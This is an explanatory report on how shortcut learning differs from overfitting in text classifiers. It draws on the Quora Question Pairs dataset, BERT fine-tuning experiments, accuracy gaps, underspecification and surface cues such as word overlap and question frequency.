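# Shortcut Learning and Overfitting in Text Classifiers, and How Targeted Test Cases Tell Them Apart

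## What do a classifier's training and test scores measure?

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". In machine learning, developers adjust the program until its labels mostly match the known labels of a set of training examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. They then count how often it is right on new examples. A classifier can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may overfit, fitting details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Or it may learn a shortcut, which is a rule that relies on some surface feature of the text and works on ordinary test data, although the designers of the task meant the label to depend on something else. The usual scores are not enough to tell these failures apart, because of how developers train a classifier and where the test examples come from.

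### Duplicate questions and the Quora data

The running example is duplicate-question detection, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. "What is the most populous state in the USA?" has the same answer as "Which state in the United States has the most people?", so the two are duplicates, even though they share only a few words. "What are the most important things you should teach an adult?" and "What are the most important things you should teach a kid?" are not duplicates. Their wording is almost identical, but they need different answers.

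Quora, a question-and-answer website, used the population pair in 2017 to explain why it wanted an automatic detector. Its policy was to have one page for each distinct question. Quora explained in its announcement, which Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release* reproduces, that a single page lets readers find all the answers in one place and lets writers reach an audience that would otherwise be split across several pages. In an undated guide for people who review proposed merges, Quora also warns that merging the wrong questions puts answers on pages where they make no sense, and it asks reviewers to keep questions separate when in doubt.

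The announcement came with a dataset, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which researchers have used widely since. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019) reports that it holds 404,290 labelled pairs, of which 255,027 (63.08%) are non-duplicates and 149,263 (36.92%) are duplicates. The pairs contain 537,933 different questions, 111,780 of which appear in more than one pair.

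That balance reflects how Quora built the dataset more than what people ask on the site. The company's original sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it added non-duplicates, including some pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. It also filtered out some material, such as questions with extremely long details, and cautioned that the result is not representative of the site's questions. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) instead pairs every QQP test question with every other and infers the missing labels from the existing ones, which makes about one pair in 200,000 a duplicate.

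How the labellers understood "duplicate" is harder to establish. Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation*, looked for a detailed account from Quora, found none, and assumed some mix of human and automated decisions. The organisers of a Kaggle competition on the data, whose text is copied in *Quora Question Pair Analysis* on GitHub, said that human experts had assigned the labels and warned that the labels were subjective and noisy. Their statement is better evidence than Theron's inference, but it doesn't define "duplicate" either. The closest thing to a definition is in Quora's merge guide, which counts two questions as duplicates if they ask for the same information and good answers to one would be good answers to the other. By this rule, "How is life in London?" is not a duplicate of a question that also asks for a comparison with New York,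 since answers to the added part would not fit the first question. Meta Stack Exchange, the discussion site for another family of question-and-answer sites, describes a similar test for merging. However, there is no evidence that QQP's labellers worked from Quora's guide, and some of their labels fit it badly.

In the copy of QQP on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, two questions about why a country imports saltwater taffy are labelled "duplicate", although one names Japan and the other Austria. Two questions about pewter that differ only in whether they compare it with gold or with aluminum are labelled "not duplicate". *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) reports 30 pairs of word-for-word identical questions labelled "not duplicate". For their student project *Quora Question Duplication*, Dadashov, Sakshuwong and Yu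 had someone relabel 200 random pairs without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched 83.5% of the old ones. The relabeller did not have the original instructions, so part of the disagreement may come from a different idea of the task rather than mistakes. Even so, a classifier that judged every pair correctly would not score 100% on QQP, because the score measures agreement with these labels. Some later datasets came with fuller documentation. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) reports that, for the Turkish counterpart of QQP, two annotators judged each of the uncertain pairs and an expert settled their disagreements.

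### Training

A classifier for this task takes in two questions and puts out a probability that they are duplicates. Inside it are numerical parameters, often millions of them, and training means finding values for the parameters that make the probabilities agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the loss. Dadashov and colleagues used the common choice, cross-entropy, which comes to

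loss = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

where n is the number of training pairs and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct label of pair i. A pair to which the model gave 0.9 for the correct label adds 0.11 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 the pair adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident errors cost the most. The training procedure works through the examples in small batches, computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

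Most developers start with a pretrained model rather than random parameters. The model has already learned a good deal about language from unlabelled text, and developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled pairs. Most experiments on this subject use BERT, a model published by Google researchers in 2018 that is tiny by present standards. It was pretrained largely by guessing hidden words in a corpus of over three billion words. To fine-tune it on QQP, developers join the two questions into one sequence with a separator between them, add one new output layer that turns BERT's internal representation into the two label probabilities, and train the whole network on the cross-entropy loss.

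The formula contains no term for meaning, so any parameters that give high probability to the right labels on the training pairs score well. The trained classifier's decision rule is the mapping from inputs to labels that it in fact applies. Whether this rule is related to the meaning of the questions depends on the data and on what the network learns easily.

### Held-out data

The training score is the share of training pairs that the finished classifier labels correctly. It measures how well the classifier fits those pairs, but it overestimates accuracy on new text. Training adjusts the parameters to fit these particular pairs, and a network with over a hundred million parameters, like BERT, can memorize many individual answers.

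Developers therefore hold back some data. Dadashov and colleagues divided QQP at random into about 243,000 pairs for training, 80,000 for development and 80,000 for testing. The development set is for choices made while building the classifier, such as which of several versions to keep. The test set should play no part in those choices, since a version picked for its test score has an advantage on that test. A training score well above the test score is the usual sign of overfitting.

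A random split assigns each pair to the training set or the test set by chance, so any regularity in the training pairs will appear in the test pairs at about the same rate, whether it comes from how people phrase questions, from Quora's search for "related questions" or from a labeller's habit. The test pairs form a same-distribution test set, often called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test set because each example is a separate draw from the same source.

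Published splits of QQP meet this description only roughly. *Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching for Natural Language Sentences* (2017) used a test set of 5,000 random duplicates and 5,000 random non-duplicates, while the share of duplicates in its training set stayed close to the original 37%. Pairs with the same label come from the same source in both sets, but the proportions of the labels differ. Another problem is that some questions appear in several pairs, so a random split of pairs can put the same question in both sets, and a "new" test pair can contain a question the classifier trained on. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* avoids this by splitting the data by question and keeping any two questions that Quora had paired in the same set.

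A shifted test set, or out-of-distribution test set, differs from the training data in some systematic way. For example, *Augmented SBERT* (2020) uses duplicate-question data from Quora, from the technical forums AskUbuntu and SuperUser, and from the support pages of the telephone company Sprint. If a classifier trained on Quora's questions about films and careers scores lower on data from the other sites, thecause could be the change in topics, in writing habits or in how the non-duplicates were chosen. Researchers can also create a shift deliberately by changing one property of the text while holding the rest as steady as they can, which makes a drop in score much easier to interpret.

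### Accuracy and the precision-recall curve

Accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier turns a probability into a label by applying a threshold, usually 0.5. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the accuracy of a constant answer, which always gives the most common label. The constant answer "not duplicate" scores 63% on the full QQP dataset and 50% on the balanced test set of *Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching for Natural Language Sentences*. On the set of all possible pairs, where one in 200,000 is a duplicate, it scores 99.9995% even though it never finds a duplicate.

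Precision is the share of the pairs marked "duplicate" that really are duplicates, and recall is the share of the real duplicates that the classifier marks. Both depend on the threshold. The table below lists ten invented test pairs in order of the probability that a classifier gives to "duplicate". Each row shows the precision and recall if that pair and all the pairs above it are marked "duplicate".

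| Probability of "duplicate" | Correct label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | duplicate | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | duplicate | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | not duplicate | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | duplicate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | not duplicate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | duplicate | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | not duplicate | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | not duplicate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | not duplicate | 0.44 | 1.00 |
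| 0.05 | not duplicate | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier marks the top five pairs as duplicates. Three of them are, and it misses the duplicate at 0.40. It gets seven of the ten pairs right, for an accuracy of 70%, against 60% for the constant answer. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves down the table, and the area under it summarizes the whole ranking. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision over the rows that hold a duplicate: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1. On a large test set, a random ranking gives roughly the share of duplicates, which is 0.37 for QQP.

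The area depends only on how the classifier ranks the pairs. If the classifier halved all its probabilities, none would reach 0.5, so it would mark no duplicates and its accuracy would fall to 60%, but the area would stay at 0.85. A low accuracy with a high area therefore suggests a badly placed threshold. When both are low, the classifier is ranking the pairs badly.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduces a test set of reordered sentences, reports both measures on QQP's ordinary test data. A fine-tuned BERT reached an accuracy of 90.5% and an area of 96.3%. A much simpler bag-of-words model, which compares the words and two-word sequences in each question and uses no other information about word order, reached 83.2% and 89.5%. The scores of such baselines vary a good deal with how they are built. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (Chen, Ji and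 Evans, 2020) describes its bag-of-words model in nearly the same terms but reports an accuracy of 64.75%, barely above that of the constant answer. BERT's accuracy differed less between the two papers, at 90.1% in the second.

Both of BERT's figures are also higher than the human relabeller's 83.5%. That 83.5% is weak evidence about how people compare with machines, because the relabeller lacked the instructions and labelled only 200 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about five points either way. BERT, however, had hundreds of thousands of examples from which to learn the labellers' conventions, including the arbitrary ones. Learning those conventions, as well as understanding the text, raises the score on a test set from the same distribution.

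Test accuracy estimates the probability that the classifier's answer will match the label on another pair from the same source. For an accuracy a on n test pairs, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% on 10,000 pairs, that is 0.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy very probably lies within 0.6 points of the measured one. More test pairs from the same source narrow this margin, but they don't show how well the classifier would do on a different source. For example, on the set of all possible pairs, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the non-duplicates would produce about 2,000 false positives for every real duplicate.

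Test accuracy also doesn't identify a classifier's decision rule. Two classifiers with quite different rules can have the same accuracy, and if a kind of pair makes up 0.1% of the test set, getting every such pair wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found errors of this sort when they paired each question with itself. Their BERT model, which scored 90.1% on QQP, labeled 2.4% of these identical pairs as non-duplicates. It also changed its answer on 3.7% of ordinary pairs when they swapped the order of the two questions. The bag-of-words model made neither mistake, though its accuracy was lower. The bag-of-words version that Zhang and colleagues trained came within eight points of BERT while ignoring nearly all word order, so a score in the eighties on QQP doesn't prove that a classifier can identify what either question means.

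## How does taking a shortcut differ from overfitting?

Zhang and colleagues' bag-of-words model scored in the eighties on pairs outside its training set, so most of what it learned carries over to new pairs from the same source. If it still learned the wrong thing, the problem is a shortcut rather than overfitting.

### A taxonomy of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from overfitting by which tests a decision rule passes. They start with all possible rules and add requirements one at a time. A rule must first classify the training examples correctly, then a test set from the same distribution, and then test sets from shifted distributions. Each requirement narrows the set of rules, and the rule the designers intended is in the smallest set.

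Geirhos and colleagues use the example of a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The table gives examples of rules that pass each stage. The column on duplicate questions and the memorized list of pictures are illustrations added here, and the other rules come from Geirhos and colleagues.

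| What the rule gets right | Stars and moons | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not even the training examples | Answer "star" if the picture has a white pixel | Always answer "duplicate" |
| Only the training examples | Look the picture up in a memorized list | Look the pair up in a memorized list |
| Training examples and same-distribution tests | Go by location, or by the number of white pixels | Go by word overlap |
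| Shifted tests as well | Go by shape | Go by whether the questions ask the same thing |

The white-pixel rule fails even on the training pictures because the moons contain white pixels too. The memorized list works for the training pictures but doesn't cover new ones. If a rule is right on the training pictures but wrong on new pictures from the same source, Geirhos and colleagues say it relies on overfitting features.

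Rules based on location, pixel count and shape all give the right answers on new pictures from the same source, so the same-distribution test can't show which one a network has learned. Counting pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars. Pictures with the objects in new places would expose the location rule, and pictures with objects of random size would expose the pixel-counting rule. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the test pictures so that location no longer predicted the label, their network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location.

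*Shortcuts*, published in The Gradient, points out that location and shape were equally valid under the training conditions, so there was no reason to expect the network to rely on shape over location. The network's design also mattered. It was fully connected, so it could give every position in the picture its own weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would have ruled out the location shortcut.

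In this taxonomy, a shortcut works on new examples that resemble the training data, whereas an overfitted rule fails on them. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a network with a shortcut does generalize, but not in the way its designers intended. For example, a network that tells stars from moons by their location will sort new pictures correctly as long as the shapes stay in their usual corners.

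Real classifiers don't fit neatly into one set, because the taxonomy assumes that a rule either solves a test or doesn't. A fine-tuned BERT gets about 90% of QQP's test pairs right, and its errors may come partly from memorized details and partly from a surface cue. Measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses at each stage is more practical.

### Two gaps in accuracy

Suppose that developers have measured a classifier's accuracy on its training set, on a same-distribution test set and on a shifted test set. They can then split the total drop into two parts:

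training − shifted = (training − same-distribution) + (same-distribution − shifted)

The same-distribution accuracy is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out and the equation holds for any classifier and any test sets. The difference between training and same-distribution accuracy is usually called the generalization gap, and it tracks overfitting. We can call the difference between same-distribution and shifted accuracy the shift gap. A shortcut shows up in the shift gap because it works on the same-distribution test but fails when the cue stops matching the label.

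An invented case makes the arithmetic concrete. Imagine a collection of question pairs, half of them duplicates, in which word overlap gives the right label for 90% of the pairs. One classifier is a lookup table. It stores every training pair with its label and tosses a coin for any pair that it has not stored. The other classifier is a pure overlap rule, which answers "duplicate" whenever the two questions share most of their words. The shifted test set consists entirely of new cue-breaking pairs, on which following the overlap gives the wrong label. These are the results, in percent and percentage points:

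| Classifier | Training | Same-distribution | Cue-breaking | Generalization gap | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Overlap rule | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The lookup table loses 50 points on new pairs. It loses no more on cue-breaking pairs, because a random guess is right half the time however many words the questions share. The overlap rule loses 90 points, all on cue-breaking pairs. It does as well on new pairs from the same source as on the training pairs, because it doesn't rely on stored pairs.

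The overlap rule's score of 0 is as informative as the gap. A classifier that had merely failed to learn the task would get about half of the cue-breaking pairs right by chance. It has to follow the cue to get all of them wrong. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), which studies shortcuts in networks of one or two layers, likewise treats near-zero accuracy on its own tests, rather than chance accuracy, as the sign of reliance on a shortcut.

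The size of the shift gap depends on the test set as well as the classifier. If a share q of the test pairs are cue-breaking, the overlap rule's accuracy is 1 − q. At q = 10%, as in the original data, there is no shift gap. At q = 50%, the rule scores 50%, the same as the lookup table, so the shifted results alone don't distinguish the two classifiers. Their same-distribution scores still do, at 90% for the rule and 50% for the lookup table.

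### Other causes of a shift gap

A shift gap doesn't prove that a classifier has taken a shortcut, because a classifier without one would also lose accuracy if the new examples were harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could and weren't trying to break any cue, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original ImageNet levels, and they concluded that their new images were slightly harder.

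*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists three sources of a drop in performance on a new test set. The new set may contain more of the examples that were already hard in training, it may contain examples that were rare or absent in training, or the relation between inputs and labels may have changed. A duplicate detector that moved from Quora to a technical forum could face all three.

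To estimate how much each source contributes, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell the two datasets apart. They use its output to give more weight to examples that could have come from either dataset, then compare the model's losses on this shared group. In one of their applications, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict employment was 70% accurate in that state and 61% accurate in Maryland.

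Cai and colleagues' method also allows researchers to replace the full input with a chosen feature. If that feature were word overlap, the failure of the overlap rule would appear as a change in the relation between overlap and label, which is more specific than a drop in accuracy. However, they tested the method on census records and satellite images, and it may not work as well on text.

A small shift gap also does not prove that there is no shortcut. The overlap rule has no shift gap when the new test set contains the usual 10% of cue-breaking pairs. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which a cue's correlation with the label in training, the classifier's use of the cue, and failure at test time do not always occur together. In one result, the classifier is drawn to the cue, which worsens its test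 performance without causing misclassification. Accuracy would not reflect this because it counts only misclassifications.

The shift gap is better evidence of a shortcut when researchers choose the shifted examples to break a particular cue, keep everything else the same, and check that people can still do the task. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) slightly edited examples from ten existing test sets, usually so that the correct label changed. To check that people could still do the task, they tested themselves on four of the ten, making sure that nobody answered examples they had written. On film reviews, the researchers' accuracy barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, while BERT's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, so extra difficulty can't explain much of BERT's drop. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, the researchers'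 score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 while the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4, so some of the model's loss probably does come from harder examples.

### What each definition depends on

To measure overfitting, a researcher needs the classifier, its training set and new examples from the same source, but doesn't need to know what the labels mean. The generalization gap would be the same if the texts were in a language the researcher couldn't read and the labels were "A" and "B".

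Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted, so nobody could identify one without knowing that. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can do well by looking at the background. The background is a shortcut if the designers want the network to classify the birds by their bodies. But if they want it to classify the birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature, and relying on the bird's body would be a mistake. The photographs and the network's rule could be identical in both cases.

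Whether word overlap is a shortcut for detecting duplicate questions also depends on what the classifier is for. It is a shortcut for Quora, which wants to merge questions that have the same good answers. Another website might want a filter that takes little compute and picks out similarly worded pairs for human reviewers to compare. An overlap rule would suit that purpose even if it scored 0 on cue-breaking pairs, because the reviewers would decide which pairs were duplicates.

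Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They add that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write down the intended rule, which is why people use machine learning. But once the designers have said what they want, people can usually agree on the right answer for a particular pair of questions, and whether the classifier gives that answer is a matter of fact. A test for shortcuts therefore needs examples with a clear right answer. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, testing a network on white noise after training it on photographs shifts the test data, but there are no correct labels to score the network against.

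More formal definitions also need something to represent the intended concept. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a target rule for this, and defines a shortcut as a simpler rule that agrees with the target rule on every training input. This definition is narrower than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who don't require a shortcut to be simpler than the intended rule.

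An example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* also shows that memorizing is different from overfitting. The task is to recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set contains every string of up to four symbols, a list that accepts only 01 and 0011 is right about all of them but wrong about 000111. This list counts as a shortcut, although it is a lookup table like the table of question pairs in the invented case. Every new test string of up to four symbols is already in the training set, so the list has no generalization gap and fails only on longer strings. The table of question pairs fails on nearly every new pair because there is no such limit on the number of possible questions.

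### Where the terms get mixed up

Researchers don't always use these terms this way. Gardner and colleagues conclude that models have "overfit" to artifacts in existing datasets, meaning accidental regularities left by the way people collected the data. Their evidence is that models are less accurate on edited examples than on the ordinary test sets. This report calls that difference a shift gap and the failure shortcut learning. Gardner and colleagues put "overfit" in quotation marks themselves, which suggests they were using the word loosely. It is a reasonable use in one sense, since such a model does fit its dataset too closely if "dataset" includes the test data. But a reader who took the word literally might look for the problem in the generalization gap, where it would not appear.

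Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, describe overfitting as shortcut learning. They trained nine kinds of classifier on LIAR, a collection of about 12,800 short political statements with six labels ranging from "pants-fire" to "true". Their most extreme case was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and had an accuracy of 99.9% on the training set and 24.9% on the standard test set. They call this 75-point gap evidence of "shortcut learning" and suggest that the models had memorized particular politicians and slogans.

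This is overfitting by the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, whom Hasan and colleagues cite for the term, because the standard test set comes from the same collection as the training set. Hasan and colleagues' explanation also suggests overfitting. If a politician's name predicted the label throughout the collection, a classifier that relied on the name would also do well on the test statements. A name that predicts the label only in the training set is a coincidence of that set. Some of the 24.9% may still come from real shortcuts, but comparing training and test scores can't show that.

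"Overfitting" also describes what happens when researchers repeatedly evaluate a model on the same test set and keep the versions that score best. This inflates the same-distribution accuracy, which makes the generalization gap in the two-gap equation look too small and the shift gap too large, so overfitting can be mistaken for a shortcut.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets to check for overfitting to the old ones, which researchers had used to tune models for almost ten years. They found little sign of it. The models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the later models had improved by overfitting to the old test set, their gains should have shrunk on the new one. This result is for images, so it doesn't establish how much models have overfit to any particular text benchmark.

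### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do about equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Some of these classifiers may follow the intended rule and others a shortcut. The training data and the test score don't determine which one the developers get, so the result can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training.

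In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data from the same source.

They then tested the classifiers on sentence pairs that swap the subject and object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the two contain the same words, so a classifier that relies on word overlap will say it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. So some runs had produced something very close to the pure overlap rule, and even the best run was only modestly better than chance. These failures were not visible in the ordinary scores,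 which lay within 1.2 points of each other.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of BERT, pretrained from different seeds, and fine-tuned each of them 20 times. The rank correlation between a classifier's accuracy on MNLI and its accuracy on the full test set that McCoy and colleagues used was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Choosing the classifier with the highest MNLI accuracy would have helped little, if at all, in avoiding the shortcut. So the shift gap of one trained classifier may be a poor guide to the gap in others trained the same way.

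There is similar evidence for QQP. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned many classifiers on QQP, MNLI and a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each task, the classifiers fell into clusters. One classifier's parameters could be moved in a straight line to another's without raising the loss much if both were in the same cluster, but the loss rose sharply between clusters. On specially designed test sets, the clusters generalized in different ways.

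Differences between runs don't always mean that the models learned different rules. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned from different seeds can disagree considerably about individual test examples even when their average accuracy is the same. These disagreements may only be scattered errors by models that learned the same rule. Showing that the rules differ requires a test aimed at a particular cue.

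D'Amour and colleagues note that a shortcut can also arise without underspecification, when using the cue gives higher same-distribution accuracy than the intended rule could reach. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information that was not in the picture, so the most accurate classifier for that data had to use the marks instead of following the intended rule.

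The invented overlap-rule example fits neither description. With correct labels, a classifier that understood the questions would score 100% on the same-distribution test and the overlap rule only 90%, so the intended rule fits the data better. Training can still produce the overlap rule if the network picks up the cue easily and learns too little from the one pair in ten that contradicts it.

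## Which surface cues predict the label in duplicate-question data, and when is using them a mistake?

Several surface cues predict the labels in QQP. Some are in the wording of the two questions. Others come from how Quora chose the pairs, and these predict the label well even without the text of the questions.

### Word overlap

The best-known cue in QQP is word overlap, meaning how many words the two questions share. Zhang and colleagues, who built PAWS, looked at the extreme case, in which both questions contain exactly the same words. QQP has about 1,000 such pairs, and only 20% of them are non-duplicates, compared with 63% of the whole dataset. Always answering "duplicate" for these pairs is therefore correct 80% of the time.

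High word overlap predicts the duplicate label in QQP because few of the non-duplicates have it. Quora drew the non-duplicates mainly from "related questions", and people seldom phrase two related questions with the same words. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) also attributes the cue to the dataset's design.

A different way of choosing pairs can reverse the association. Zhang and colleagues made new pairs by swapping words within Quora questions, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Human raters judged 67% of these pairs to be non-paraphrases. That isn't a natural rate either, because the researchers had removed nearly all the swaps that only reordered a list, most of which would have been paraphrases. Still, the same cue went with "duplicate" 80% of the time in one collection and 33% in the other.

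Low word overlap is also a cue. *SMoA* (2023), which proposes a way to train models against several cues at once, notes that paraphrase datasets also lack pairs that mean the same thing in very different words. Models trained on them tend to label such pairs "non-paraphrase". Quora's own example of a duplicate, the two questions about the most populous state, is such a pair.

The most detailed measurements across the full range of word overlap come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, another dataset for the same task. They defined overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. When overlap was above zero but below 20%, BERT correctly classified 96.7% of the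 pairs without an implication but only 55.5% of the pairs with one. At complete overlap the bias reversed, and BERT correctly classified 13.3% of the pairs without an implication and 99.7% of the pairs with one.

Between 80% and complete overlap, however, the two figures were 83.0% and 92.9%. Most of BERT's bias toward "implies" therefore appeared only when every word matched. The same thresholds may not apply to QQP, but the result is a reason to measure a classifier at several levels of overlap.

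### How often a question occurs

In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019; not the PAWS team) predicted QQP's labels without using any text. For each pair, they counted how often each question occurs in the dataset and how many other questions are paired with both. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on these three counts.

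The count-based model scored 79.63% on a balanced test set, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. The most useful count was the number of shared partners, which scored 79.66% by itself. A random forest with 15 features of the text, including word overlap and the difference in length, scored 68.20%. An LSTM, a neural network that processes the questions word by word, scored 82.58%.

A pair is usually a duplicate when both questions occur often in the data, and usually not when one occurs often and the other rarely. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that this is another result of the added non-duplicates. If Quora brought in new "related questions" to make them, many of those questions would occur only once or twice. The shared-partner count may predict the label because Quora's original sampling found groups of duplicates and paired their members with one another. Quora hasn't published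 enough detail about its sampling to check either explanation.

These counts are useless outside the dataset, because a new question typed into Quora is not yet part of any pair. The researchers also counted occurrences across the whole dataset, including the test pairs (though not their labels), which no detector in real use could do.

A classifier given only the text might still pick up some trace of how often each question occurs in the dataset. To test this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP and then paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself. All these pairs are duplicates, yet the network tended to give questions that had occurred only once a lower probability of being duplicates. This may not be a shortcut, though, because the network was trained on all these questions and could have memorized which ones tended to occur in duplicate pairs.

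The researchers also reweighted the data so that the counts would no longer predict the label. In a balanced dataset, each pair's weight is 1/P, where P is the fraction of pairs with its counts that also have its label. If 90% of the pairs with certain counts are duplicates, each duplicate among them gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each non-duplicate gets 1/0.1, or 10. Both labels then have the same total weight within that group. On the reweighted test set, the score of the classifier that used only counts fell from 79.63% to 54.40%, close to the 51.62% from always giving the same answer. The weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953, so a few pairs can have a large effect on a weighted score.

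An LSTM trained on the reweighted data scored about a point lower than the original network on the ordinary test set, but it did better on two other collections. On MSRP, a set of sentence pairs from news articles, accuracy rose from 51.94% to 56.77%. This is only weak evidence that the original network had learned a bias that went beyond particular questions, because about two thirds of the MSRP pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "duplicate" would beat both networks, and a network could gain just by giving that answer more often. The result on SICK is easier to interpret because its labels are nearly balanced, and the gain there was only 1.1 points.

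### Finding cues in a dataset

The random forest trained on counts is an extreme case of a partial-input baseline, which is a classifier trained on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to do the task. If the classifier does better than always predicting the same label, that part contains a cue. In natural language inference, the usual baseline is trained only on the hypothesis. A similar baseline trained on one question from each pair would miss word overlap, because overlap depends on both questions.

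In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) gave a small baseline network only the frequency of punctuation, the frequency of very common words such as "the" and "to", and the overlap between the two texts. They subtracted the cross-entropy loss of a model given the full text from the baseline's loss. The difference estimates how much information the task requires beyond those cues. By this measure, MNLI requires about 0.4 nats more per example than QQP (a nat is the unit of the loss when it is computed with natural logarithms).

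This difference does not by itself show that QQP is much more open to shortcuts than MNLI, because the number of labels alone could produce a difference of about 0.4 nats. Guessing evenly gives a loss of log 3, or 1.10 nats, on MNLI's three labels and log 2, or 0.69 nats, on QQP's two. Zhu and colleagues note that the upper limit of their measure rises with the number of labels.

Counting how often each word occurs with each label can identify specific cues, whereas a partial-input baseline may only show that one exists. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) did this for LCQMC, a Chinese question-matching dataset. It calls a word biased if the word occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its examples have the same label. Of the 58,230 words, 15,864 (27.24%) are biased, and almost half of the training examples contain at least one of them. The word for "handy", for instance, occurs in 35 examples,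 33 of which have the same label.

The definition also includes many coincidences. If the two labels are equally common, a word that is unrelated to either and occurs three times has a one-in-four chance of appearing only in examples with the same label, which would make it "biased". A classifier that relied on such a coincidence would be overfitting rather than taking a shortcut.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistic that takes the number of occurrences into account:

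z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information about the label. "Handy" occurs 35 times, 33 of them with the same label, so p̂ is 0.943. With p₀ = 0.5, the numerator is 0.443, the denominator is 0.0845, and z is about 5.2.

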